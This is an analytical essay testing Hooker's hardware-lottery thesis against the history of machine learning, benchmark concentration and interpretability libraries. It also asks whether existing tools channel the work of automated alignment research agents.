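# The hardware lottery and automated alignment research: do existing tools decide what AI researchers study?

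## What is the hardware lottery, and what are the tools of alignment research?

A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Sara Hooker introduced the term in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), an essay that is part position paper and part history of computing. She wrote about machine learning, where people choose the ideas and a new chip takes years to develop. By 2026, AI agents were also doing research, some of it on the safety of other AI systems, using software, test sets and computing budgets that people had provided. Those tools may influence the agents' research much as, in Hooker's account, chips influenced machine learning.

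### Two claims in one definition

Hooker makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that tools affect which ideas win, because an idea that runs well on ordinary machines gets more trials and more users than one that needs hardware that is not for sale. The second, stronger claim is that hardware lotteries delay progress by "casting successful ideas as failures." This happens when researchers try a good idea on unsuitable tools, get a poor result, and conclude that the idea does not work.

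If the available chips determine which of two equally promising ideas succeeds, the field may lose very little. To show that it lost something, one has to show that the rejected idea would have done well with other tools, and Hooker concedes that this counterfactual is hard to model. Researchers can make the comparison only when the right tool appears later and somebody tries the idea again. Those cases are a skewed sample because they leave out good ideas that never got the right tool.

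Hooker also relies on what she calls the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's line about unhappy families. Under this principle, an endeavour fails if any one of several necessary things is missing, and tools are one of them. But a failed project has usually lacked several of these things, so it is easy to blame the tools even though it is hard to prove that they caused the failure.

### Babbage, neural networks and LISP

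Hooker's earliest case is the Analytical Engine, which the mathematician Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s. The Computer History Museum describes a machine with separate memory and processing units and punched-card input, arguably the first programmable computer. Babbage never built it, partly because, according to Hooker, he had difficulty making the parts precisely enough. Others rediscovered the stored program and conditional branching about a century later, when electronic components let them show that the ideas worked.

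It is doubtful that a lack of precision stopped Babbage. The Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* recounts how the Science Museum in London built another of Babbage's machines, Difference Engine No. 2, from his drawings of 1847–9, taking care never to exceed the precision he could have achieved. The team completed the 8,000-part machine in 2002, and it works. Swade (1999), the curator who led the project, adds in his talk *Babbage Difference Engine #2* that machines of Babbage's day could repeat a part to within one and a half thousandths of an inch. Work on the first Difference Engine stopped in 1833 because Babbage and his engineer quarrelled over compensation for moving the workshop, with about 10,000 of 25,000 parts made and costs out of control. This evidence concerns the difference engines, which only calculated tables, and not the more ambitious Analytical Engine, so it does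 not refute Hooker outright. But it makes Babbage a weak example, because although his contemporaries did write off a good idea, his tools may not have been to blame.

Neural networks are a much better example of the hardware lottery. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between units. The standard training procedure, backpropagation, calculates how much each connection contributed to the network's error. Hooker says it was invented in 1963 and reinvented in 1976 and 1988. In 1989 researchers paired it with deep convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image. Yet the field did not accept deep networks as a promising direction until decades after most of the techniques behind them had been invented.

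Her explanation is that the ordinary processors (CPUs) of the period were poorly suited to training neural networks. Training consists largely of multiplying matrices, which can be split into many small calculations and done in parallel. CPUs handled instructions one after another and moved data through a single channel to memory, so they handled networks of many layers poorly. Graphics processors (GPUs), developed for video games and animation, do simple operations in parallel, and researchers began using them for training in the 2000s.

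Several groups tried to build the right machine earlier, in the 1980s and 1990s, but custom silicon cost too much to revise and there was no consumer market to pay for it. Hooker estimates that a next-generation chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop. This is a switching cost, the money and time researchers must spend on new tools before they can fairly test an idea that existing tools support less well.

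Papers from the years of the change mostly support her account. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010) reports a then-record error rate of 0.35% on a famous test of handwritten digits, using "good old on-line back-propagation" on a plain network, sped up by graphics cards (GPUs). Two years later, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that convolutional networks had until then been "prohibitively expensive" to apply at large scale to high-resolution images. They trained one with 60 million parameters in five to six days on two GPUs. A variant of it won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

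The saving was enormous. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, set out to match an earlier system that had used 16,000 CPU cores in 1,000 machines. They trained networks of comparable size on three machines, each with two quad-core processors and four GPUs. (Hooker's essay gives the smaller system as two CPU cores and four GPUs in all, which is too low.)

In the same paper, each unit in the network looked at only a small patch of the image, so most entries in the weight matrix were zero. The team's first GPU code for such matrices reached 300 billion operations a second on cards capable of more than a trillion. Coates and colleagues then altered the network to suit the cards. They regrouped the units into blocks that shared a patch, which turned the work into ordinary dense multiplication, and the main operations ran at 700 to 900 billion a second.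 This is a small example of channelling, the movement of research effort toward questions and methods that the available tools make easy to pursue.

But Krizhevsky and colleagues had more than GPUs. They also had 1.2 million labelled training images, a collection of a size that had only recently become possible, and a type of unit that learned six times faster than the usual kind in one of their tests. There is also a rival explanation for the earlier neglect of neural networks. Mikel Olazaran, writing in *Social Studies of Science*, argues that the official verdict that neural networks had to be abandoned resulted from the rise of symbolic AI, a competing school with its own system for allocating resources and its own authority structure. A lack of money and standing might have held neural networks back even on better machines. The two explanations are compatible, and the historical record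 doesn't show how much weight each deserves.

Hooker's software example is the competing school, symbolic AI, which tried to reproduce reasoning with a store of facts and explicit rules. The languages LISP and Prolog handled logical expressions well, and for most of the period up to the mid-1990s, students of AI had to master one or both. Writing a neural network in either was cumbersome, and most people who wanted one worked in lower-level languages such as C++. Better software for neural networks appeared only in the 2000s. Hooker concludes that symbolic AI's long popularity depended partly on how well it fitted these languages. That seems right, but people also build and adopt languages for the work they already want to do. As with any popular research tool, some of the fit may be a result of the field's preferences rather than a cause of them.

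### One cycle of automated alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. It depends unusually heavily on its tools. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that nobody can safely release an advanced system into a dangerous situation to see whether it misbehaves. Researchers instead measure proxies, such as honesty tests or signals from inside the model, and then judge what the results imply. Trustworthiness can't be measured directly the way skill at arithmetic can, so if no proxy exists for a given idea, researchers can't easily tell whether it works.

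An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes, runs and interprets alignment experiments with little human help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe a complete research cycle in which five agents work in parallel on one known fault in a small language model, such as sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken belief. The agents fix the fault mainly by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset.

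Before the cycle starts, four helper agents search the web and compile a shared survey of methods, with recipes detailed enough to reproduce. Each AAR begins by reading the survey, a briefing that lists the tests and the model's current scores, and a leaderboard of earlier attempts. It ranks a few candidate methods and writes up its first choice as a short paper without results, citing at least five other works. It also writes the training code, which a monitoring model inspects and can reject. Training then takes about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program scores the trained model, and the AAR posts the score and code to a shared forum. A fresh session then begins, with a memory file carrying over what the agent has tried. The cycle repeats for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop improving.

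For each test *b*, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed(*b*) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions across three to five tests, so a method that leaves even one test at its starting level gets zero. The agents hill-climb, which means they repeatedly change a method and keep the changes that raise a score. Benefits that the chosen tests don't measure add nothing to a method's score.

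In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They gave the agents no set workflow, because prescribing one had made the results worse in development runs. The agents still needed much the same equipment as agents that follow a set workflow.

### The tools such a cycle needs

Research tools are everything used to run an experiment: chips, software libraries, datasets, benchmarks, evaluation harnesses and access to models. Researchers have limited time on chips. Chen and colleagues allow each method roughly 30 minutes on one H200, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia, which rules out any idea that needs a week of training. Wen and colleagues picked small models partly so that each fine-tuning run would take less than two hours. They report that directions involving reinforcement learning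 (training by reward) mostly failed on those models, and suspect that the same directions might work on more capable ones. If they are right, this is a small-scale example of Hooker's second claim.

Libraries are reusable code. The agents in that project had helper functions for training and running models, so an agent could try a new training objective without writing the rest of the code. Other libraries support interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. A common tool in this field is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features that people may be able to interpret.

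Datasets supply the examples for training and testing. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. MASK, a benchmark for deception, establishes what a model believes and then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure. An evaluation harness, such as Inspect, is software that runs a model through tests and scores the results. An auditing tool called Petri runs on Inspect. It uses one AI model to invent a scenario and converse with the model under test, and a judge model to grade the worst behaviour in the conversation.

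Researchers with black-box access to a model see only its outputs, while those with white-box access also see its weights and internal activity. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so anyone can have white-box access to it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plain-language account of the weak-to-strong project, mentions in a footnote that all projects in the company's fellowship programme use open-weight models. Such an arrangement determines, before any agent has had an idea, which models the agents can study.

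### Merit, ease of testing and effort

Two ideas might prove equally valuable if tested properly, but one can be tested with existing libraries and an existing benchmark, while the other first needs a new dataset. The question is whether this difference in ease of testing changes how much automated effort each idea gets.

Some preference for ideas that existing tools can test would be sensible. In Chen and colleagues' project, five agents produced roughly 150 scored methods per fault in at most 48 hours, or about 30 each, so an agent that spent one day building a new tool would give up about 15 attempts. This preference becomes a hardware lottery in Hooker's stronger sense when people treat the lack of results for an idea that needs new tools as evidence against it. A field that corrects itself quickly would find the mistake, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks safe ways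 to learn from its errors. They also include deciding how to divide effort between research directions among the tasks that humans supervise badly.

Published papers also influence research, and their influence is easy to confuse with that of tools. On power seeking, another of the ten faults in the study by Chen and colleagues, 95% of the agents' methods trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers attributed such convergence to the dominant literature. They may well be right, but a method that is common in the literature usually has good code and ready datasets too, so the figure alone cannot separate the effect of what the agents had read from the effect of what they could easily run.

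Human instructions are the other confounder. Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, one of which was to use interpretability tools. If that agent then used them, it was following a suggestion, so its choice is weak evidence that the tools themselves attracted it. Prohibitions also affect which methods agents use. In the later study, the monitor barred agents from copying a stronger model's answers, and 74% of the methods drew on the target model's own outputs instead. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of agents that create benchmarks, found that people still play a pivotal part in directing them, especially in choosing ideas.

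Tools and instructions sometimes overlap. A benchmark named in an agent's briefing is a tool because it makes one kind of result easier to obtain, and an instruction because the agent learns from it what to improve. An experimenter could separate the two effects by keeping the stated goal and the reading list the same, changing only which tests come ready to run, and observing what the agents work on.

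## How well does the thesis hold for machine learning?

Nobody can rerun the history of machine learning with different chips, so the evidence for Hooker's thesis is indirect. Researchers have measured what they lose when they leave the usual tools and how heavily the field relies on a few datasets. Most of these measurements date from 2018 to 2023 and describe the tools of those years. They support Hooker's first claim, that tools affect which ideas succeed, much better than her second, that tools make good ideas look like failures.

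### The cost of changing chips

Most machine-learning code relies on a framework, a large library of functions for building and training networks. The developers of PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, three popular frameworks, present them as portable between different kinds of chip. Mince, Dinh and colleagues, including Hooker, tested this in *The Grand Illusion* (2023) by running the same functions on GPUs and on TPUs, the chips that Google designed for neural networks.

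The researchers ranked each framework's functions by how often they appear in a large collection of public Python code. They took the 20 most popular functions and five at random from each tenth of the ranking, which left 63 to 65 per framework after exclusions. For each function, they adapted the framework's own tests, ran them on one chip at a time, and recorded a failure if any test failed.

| Framework | Functions that failed on the GPU | Functions that failed on the TPU | Functions slower on the TPU, among those that ran on both |
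|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

More than four-fifths of the PyTorch functions took over ten times as long on the TPU, and one sorting function went from 0.16 to 948 milliseconds. These figures probably overstate how much a real project would slow down, though. Mince and colleagues timed short functions, so a fixed delay made up a much larger share of their measurements than it would in a long training run. Two-dimensional convolution, a much heavier operation and the staple of image recognition, took only about 1.5 times as long.

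The failures are harder to dismiss. In TensorFlow and JAX, most of them occurred because nobody had written the operation for that chip. About a fifth of the TPU failures in TensorFlow and PyTorch were minor, occurring because the chip's number format was less precise than the test required. A newer GPU had almost the same failure rates as the older one, so better chips had not solved the problem.

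JAX is the exception. Its developers had TPUs in mind from the start, but it still ran nearly everything on GPUs. PyTorch's developers added TPU support later, in a separate library. The difference suggests that portability depends mainly on how much work people put into it, and that the chips themselves do little to prevent it.

Mince and colleagues had expected popular functions to move between chips more easily than obscure ones, but they mostly didn't. On the TPU, 46% of PyTorch's top 20 functions failed, compared with 44% of the whole sample. The comparison is rough because the popular group has only about 20 functions, so a difference of two functions would be a gap of ten percentage points. Still, it doesn't support the idea that only unusual methods run into problems when researchers change chips.

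The team concluded that this friction encourages researchers to stay with the tools they have. That is plausible, but they tested software and did not observe researchers choosing projects. Their study establishes that the friction was real and often large, but not whether it ever made anyone abandon a good idea. Capsule networks are an unusually well-documented case for testing that.

### Capsule networks: bad luck or a bad idea?

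Each unit in an ordinary neural network outputs a single number, whereas a capsule outputs a list of numbers, or vector. The vector's length represents the probability that an object or part is in the image, and its direction represents properties such as position and size. Each capsule predicts the outputs of the capsules in the next layer, and the network strengthens the links where the prediction agrees with the result. Researchers hoped that every image would produce its own tree of parts and wholes, which would stay the same when the viewpoint changed. The first working version, in 2017, matched the best results on simple images with fewer parameters than competing networks.

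In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, Barham and Isard (2019) found that capsule operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs and TPUs. Software for those chips depends on a small set of kernels, which are short, hand-tuned programs that each carry out one operation, and no kernel existed for capsules. Some compilers could generate new kernels automatically, but even for an ordinary convolution, an hour's search could produce one that ran eight times slower than peak performance. The best solution was to build capsules from operations that the frameworks already supported, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary.

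Barham and Isard called this a "performance cliff", where researchers lose most of the machine's speed if they use operations that others haven't already identified as important. They blamed a cycle in which systems researchers keep improving performance on five-year-old benchmarks, gradually making new ideas harder to explore.

Part of the problem could be fixed even then. Nair and Jiang (2018), in *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, used one of the automatic compilers to write kernels for the network's unusual layers, and training became 2.2 times faster. But in one of Barham and Isard's own tests, the same compiler took about 17 minutes to beat a single hand-tuned kernel, and a full program contains many kernels.

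If capsules were a good idea that lost for lack of kernels, they would be a modern example of Hooker's second claim. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, give strong reasons to doubt it. They trained 121 versions of the 2017 design and checked whether the promised trees ever appeared. If they did, a capsule's links to the next layer should change from one image to the next. For a capsule *u* with *n* possible targets, they compared the variation in each link *c* across images with the variation under perfect routing, where every image activates exactly one link and all the links are used equally often:

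dynamics(*u*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ std(*c*ᵢ) / √((1/*n*)(1 − 1/*n*))

Multiplying this by *n* gives the number of targets that the capsule effectively switches between. In a five-layer network with 16 capsules in every layer except the last, capsules in the second and third layers switched between fewer than two of their 16 possible targets, so the tree was almost the same whatever the image showed. By the fourth layer, only about six of the 16 capsules were still active. Mitterreiter and colleagues traced this to vanishing gradients: the training signal fades as it passes back through the layers, so many capsules never learn anything.

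Slow kernels make training take longer, but they do not explain why the links hardly vary in a trained network. So capsule networks would probably have disappointed on better tools too. Mitterreiter and colleagues tested only one family of designs on small images, and faster experiments might have led someone to a better design. But the 2017 paper led to a lot of follow-up work, including several new ways of linking the capsules. The best capsule network that Mitterreiter and colleagues cite reached 60% accuracy on ImageNet, when leading networks of other kinds reached about 90%. Researchers tried hard to make capsules work despite the poor tools, which one would not expect if tools had decided what they studied.

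### Datasets and benchmarks

Chips and compilers affect how fast a method runs, while datasets and benchmarks affect whether other people count the result as a success. Machine learning researchers have concentrated on a few datasets and benchmarks.

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied this with Papers With Code, an online catalogue of papers and the datasets they use. Their main analysis covers 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as sentiment analysis, with yearly trends from 2015 to 2020. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality. If researchers use dataset *i* a total of *x*ᵢ times, and *n* datasets have an average of *x̄* uses, then

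G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*x̄*)

which they multiplied by *n*/(*n* − 1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if researchers use all datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. By 2020 the median task scored 0.60. A task with five datasets would get that score if researchers used one of them 68 times and each of the others eight times.

After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 over the period. The trend was weaker in language tasks, where even its direction depended on the statistical model. They also found that in most tasks, most papers used datasets made for other tasks, although in most tasks researchers had created more datasets than they had borrowed. So researchers often used borrowed datasets even when they had ones made for their own task.

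This looks like channelling, but ease of use may not be the main cause. Koch and colleagues note that researchers reuse well-known benchmarks to make their work look legitimate. A dataset also becomes more useful as more people report results on it, because the results can be compared, so some concentration is sensible. But a method that would do well on a neglected dataset may never get credit for it.

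In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani, Tay and colleagues extended Hooker's metaphor from hardware to scoring by examining how much the choice of tests matters. They took the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, and recalculated the rankings with some of the tasks left out. Across the 70 possible combinations of four tasks, six different models came first, and nearly 60 of the rankings differed in the order of the top three.

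Small differences at the top of a leaderboard therefore mean little. But about 50 of the models never came first under any choice of four tasks, so the choice of tasks could not make every model a winner. Most of the models were variants of one design, the transformer, so the experiment has little bearing on how a radically different method would fare.

The effect on later research could be larger than the effect on the ranking. Dehghani and colleagues argue that a method that gains recognition attracts more follow-up work and tuning, which then improve its results. A benchmark that wrongly ranks one model slightly above another could therefore create a real gap between them. They did not measure how often this happens.

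### Do AI tools narrow what scientists study?

More recent work has studied AI itself as a research tool, mostly in the natural sciences. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six fields, including biology, medicine and physics. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI and found 310,957. They placed every paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics lie close together, and measured how wide an area a sample of papers covered.

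The papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than the others. The range was narrower in all six fields and in more than 70% of the over 200 subfields. Scientists who used AI also published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, so they had little personal reason to avoid it. Hao and colleagues concluded that AI moves research towards the areas with the most data.

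Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, interpret this as "technology-push", in which researchers start from a powerful tool and look for problems it can handle, instead of starting from what their field needs. This interpretation is close to Hooker's first claim, but the data don't establish it. Scientists with plenty of data have the most reason to adopt AI, so they may often have chosen their topic before the tool. The AI methods in the sample were also mostly older ones, such as support vector machines, rather than language models.

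*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence to the contrary. The researchers analysed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and measured topic diversity by comparing term frequencies in random pairs of papers from the same year. The Jensen–Shannon distance they used is 0 if two papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they share none. The average distance stayed flat in physics and mathematics after language models became widely available in late 2022. It fell in the health and life sciences, but most of the fall disappeared once the researchers removed stock phrases about licences, open-source disclosures and contributors' roles.

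The two results are compatible. Hao and colleagues compared papers that used AI with papers that didn't, while Bekkerman and colleagues followed whole disciplines over time. Only 0.75% of the papers in the first study used AI, so a gap of a few per cent between them and the rest would hardly change a discipline's average. The flat lines do show that any narrowing from AI was still too small by 2025 to alter physics or mathematics as a whole.

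In computer science, however, diversity fell in an almost straight line from 2015, and if anything the fall has slowed slightly since 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the decline to the field converging on deep learning and generative AI. Hooker's thesis predicts that researchers will converge on a well-supported approach. But they would also have done so if deep learning had worked better than the alternatives, so the decline does not favour either explanation.

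Tools can also widen research. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, gave biologists structures for many proteins whose structure had been unknown. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on those proteins then grew by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. They found no such shift in early drug development. AlphaFold influenced what biologists studied, as Hooker would expect, but it drew them towards neglected subjects because it had made those easier to study.

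### Is running well on existing machines part of an idea's merit?

A critic can object that Hooker wrongly separates a method's merit from how well it runs on existing hardware. An engineer who needs a working system this year has no reason to credit a method for how it might run on a chip that doesn't exist. In the blog Computer Architecture Today, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind connect this objection with computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that the methods which make best use of growing computing power win in the end. By that standard, deep learning succeeded on its merits.

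Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg answer that when everyone uses hardware built for multiplying matrices, nobody finds out what the alternatives could do, so the dominance of one approach may be the hardware lottery's biggest effect. This answer is too convenient, because it treats the success of matrix methods as evidence of a lottery, and it is then hard to see what evidence could count against one.

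A better answer defines the loss. Suppose an idea is worth *V* on existing tools and *W* on tools that suit it, and that building those tools costs *C*. The field loses by dropping the idea only if *W* − *C* exceeds the worth of the idea it pursues instead. The critic is right that fit with existing machines is part of *V*, but experiments on those machines measure only *V*, and it is a mistake to treat that as an estimate of *W*.

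On this view, even the long neglect of neural networks is less clearly an error. *C* was enormous when custom chips were the only suitable hardware, and it fell only with GPUs. Researchers in 1990 could reasonably have decided that they couldn't afford to pursue deep networks, but if Hooker is right, they wrongly concluded that deep networks didn't work.

Another objection is that she reverses cause and effect, because people build tools for ideas that already look promising. Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, gives examples. Google designed the TPU together with TensorFlow for neural networks, and got 30 to 80 times more computation per watt. Neural networks were already successful by then, so in this case the hardware followed the idea. But chips have also shaped methods. Researchers designed FlashAttention, a fast way to compute a central step in language models, around the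 memory of existing chips.

The objection is correct that good tool support is often a result of success, so counting how many successful ideas had good tools proves very little. Better evidence comes from tools that existed for unrelated reasons, as GPUs did. The objection is also compatible with a feedback loop in which companies build chips for an idea that has an early lead, and the chips extend that lead. An early accident can then have lasting effects, even if every later investment is reasonable.

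### Ideas that won without good support

Machine translation fits the thesis poorly. Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, describe how statistical systems, which translated with large tables of phrases, dominated the field for about a decade from 2005. These systems had free software, huge collections of text and Google's backing. The standard metric, BLEU, may also have favoured them, as researchers had suspected as early as 2005. Neural translation abruptly displaced them despite these advantages.

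Hooker's defenders can fairly reply that neural translation won only once new hardware had made it practical, which is also how Saphra and colleagues explain it. But once suitable chips were available, the older method lost despite its advantages in software, data and perhaps scoring. Lock-in to a software library or a metric therefore seems weaker than lock-in to hardware, at least when the rival method is much better.

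The same history shows that researchers can overcome a software disadvantage with few resources. For several years, large companies won most of the contests for translation into English, where data was plentiful. In 2013 an academic group with modest hardware won convincingly, which Saphra and colleagues credit to KenLM, an efficient library for building language models.

Some ideas also went unused because they failed a fair trial, not because they were unlucky. Academic researchers used grammar to improve translation when they had little data, and when one of their methods looked promising, Google tested it at full scale. None of this work led to a lasting invention, and Google's statistical system remained a phrase table to the end.

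The thesis holds in a limited form. Tools affect how soon researchers can test an idea properly and how many of them can afford to try. If the missing tool is a chip, a good idea may wait decades. If it is software, a few people can sometimes write it themselves, as Nair and Jiang partly did for capsules, and AI agents have since made software much cheaper to write. There is little evidence that tools regularly shut out good ideas permanently, although an idea that nobody ever went back to would leave no evidence.

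Neural translation systems also competed in public contests with agreed scores, so their success was hard to overlook. Without an agreed test, researchers who retry an old idea with better tools have no such way to show that it now works, and its earlier failure may still count against it.

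## What have interpretability libraries made easy to study?

Interpretability has no equivalent of the public translation contest. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field has no agreed standards for judging success, which leaves more room for convenience to influence what people study. Much of that convenience comes from a few free software libraries for examining language models and from trained components that companies have released.

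### One experiment, written three ways

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which reads it and adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and they call the numbers the model computes along the way activations. In a basic interpretability experiment, a researcher reads some activations, changes them and observes what happens to the output. The researcher has to change them because an activation can accompany a behaviour without causing it.

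*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) gives an example that uses Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. The experimenter sets three units in a middle layer to 10, and the model completes the prompt "The truth is the" with "lie" rather than "truth".

To do this by hand in PyTorch, the researcher finds the right component of the model and writes a short function that overwrites the three numbers. They attach the function to the component as a hook, which PyTorch calls whenever that component runs. They then convert the prompt to tokens, run the model, detach the hook so that it doesn't affect later runs, and look up the highest-scoring next token. The intervention takes six lines of code. A larger nuisance is that developers name the parts of their models differently, so code that refers to GPT-2's layers by name fails on a Llama model.

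TransformerLens, a library that Neel Nanda originally developed, removes that nuisance by using the same names for every model it supports. The TransformerLens migration guide describes a single call that runs the model and returns its output and a store of its activations, where the researcher can look up the three units by their standard names. A second call runs the model with the researcher's own function attached at a named point.

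With NNsight, the same intervention takes three lines. The researcher opens a block of code and writes the change as an ordinary assignment, as if the activation already existed. The library records these statements and executes them when the model runs.

| | By hand in PyTorch | TransformerLens | NNsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Any PyTorch model, with new code for each design | About two dozen families at version 2.0; 48 architectures since April 2026 | Any PyTorch model |
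| Names of internal parts | Differ between models | The same for all supported models | Differ between models |
| Reading and changing activations | One hook for each access point | One call to store activations, another to change them | Direct assignment to any component's input or output |
| Other operations | Whatever the researcher writes | Text generation and standard analyses of attention | Gradients, step-by-step generation, training loops |

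The jump in the TransformerLens row reflects a change of design. Earlier versions contained one general transformer, and volunteers had to fit every new model into it. Larson (2026), who now maintains the library, admits in *TransformerLens 3.0* that "new model support lagged behind the field" and that requests for specific models kept piling up. The new version leaves each model's original code in place and adds a thin adapter, and Larson is building a tool with which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, drafts the adapters. Dumas (2025) took a similar approach in *nnterp*, but started from NNsight and added standard names on top of it for 21 families of models.

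A good programmer could have written any of these experiments by hand. The libraries reduced the work involved, but more for some models than for others. Researchers could test a new idea in an afternoon on a model that TransformerLens already supported, but with an unsupported model they first had to add it or learn another tool.

*vLLM-Lens* has made some experiments on very large models easier to run. Its developers built it because existing tools did not support the largest open-weight models or were too slow on them. Released in 2026 from a UK government code repository, it builds on software that companies use to run models quickly. In one test, it generated 1,000 completions from a 30-billion-parameter model while saving one layer's activations, and was 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. Its developers had tuned it on the same computer cluster they used for the test, and they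 report that a forthcoming version of NNsight roughly matches it on a single GPU. Researchers can now use *vLLM-Lens* to test a lie detector on a trillion-parameter model in under five minutes, but they would have to extend it to study what a single attention component does in that model, because it works only with the residual stream.

### When the software changes the result

Libraries can also affect whether a measurement is correct. A transformer's attention steps score how much each token should draw on each earlier one. Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google, then applies soft-capping, which smoothly compresses the scores to keep them within a fixed limit. Some faster attention kernels omit this step.

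The problem appears in an appendix to the study by Chen and colleagues, in a human researcher's proposal for making Gemma 2 more honest. The researcher specified the "eager" attention code for all training because the faster kernels drop the soft-capping and corrupt the training loss, the error that training is supposed to reduce. The eager code's only drawback is that it is somewhat slower. Someone who didn't know about the problem would train a slightly different model from the one they meant to study, and might blame a poor result on their idea, as in Hooker's second claim.

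Interpretability experiments that read attention scores run slower than others. FlashAttention, an optimisation that suits the memory of existing chips, is fast partly because it never stores the full table of scores. Dumas's library therefore has to switch to the slower eager code to show them.

Ordinary software updates can also introduce bugs. Most researchers load open-weight models through a library from Hugging Face. According to Dumas, in version 4.54 the layers of Llama and Qwen models began to return their activations directly instead of inside a tuple, a kind of container. Code that had taken the first item in the tuple now took the first example in the batch, often without an error message. Dumas says this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. His own library detected the change on the first day because it tests every model at loading.

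### Why did researchers study weak models?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also surveyed which models interpretability researchers study. They took 184 papers from a recent review of the field and recorded the largest open-weight model in each, along with its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Guessing on this test earns 25%. If a model had no recorded score, they estimated one from similar models. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%, although much stronger open-weight models had become available during that time.

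Publication delay probably accounts for some of this, since a paper from mid-2023 may describe experiments from the year before. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cautiously suggest that engineering and infrastructure barriers also contributed. They had an interest in this explanation, because they had built NNsight and its remote service to remove those barriers.

Hardware limits make the largest models hard to study. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory, so it has to be spread over several machines. But laboratories with high-end GPUs could already study models of up to 70 billion parameters, so hardware doesn't explain why they would choose a model that barely does better than guessing. For a student without such GPUs, it may be the whole explanation.

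Software support is harder to separate from cost. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, recommend TransformerLens partly because it reduces the need for large-scale computing, and they give the GPT-2 family, from 2019, as their example of the models it makes accessible. The backlog Larson describes is better evidence that software held researchers back, because the people who filed the requests had already chosen a model to study and were waiting for the library to support it.

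Small models can also be the right scientific choice. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tested whether one internal component, an attention head that attends to the previous token, develops in the same way each time somebody trains a model. Trott used Pythia, a family of models whose developers had released nine versions of each size, trained from different random starting points, along with snapshots taken during training. He compared four sizes at 16 snapshots each, 576 models in all, on a 2022 Mac laptop. The heads appeared at about the same point in training in every version, somewhat earlier in the larger models. Nobody could run this study on a leading model, because no developer has released nine separately trained versions of one.

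Trott's choice of Pythia was sensible, but it depended on tool support that someone else had already provided, as scientific convenience often does. Pythia was convenient because its developers had released snapshots from training, which make it easy to study how the model develops. This is very hard to do with most other models.

Academic incentives offer another explanation. Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability papers can get published for a new method without showing that it is useful. A researcher who needs only a clean example has little reason to struggle with a large model. In 2026, Orgad and colleagues still described small models and simplified tasks as common in the field, though this is a judgement rather than a count like the one from 2024.

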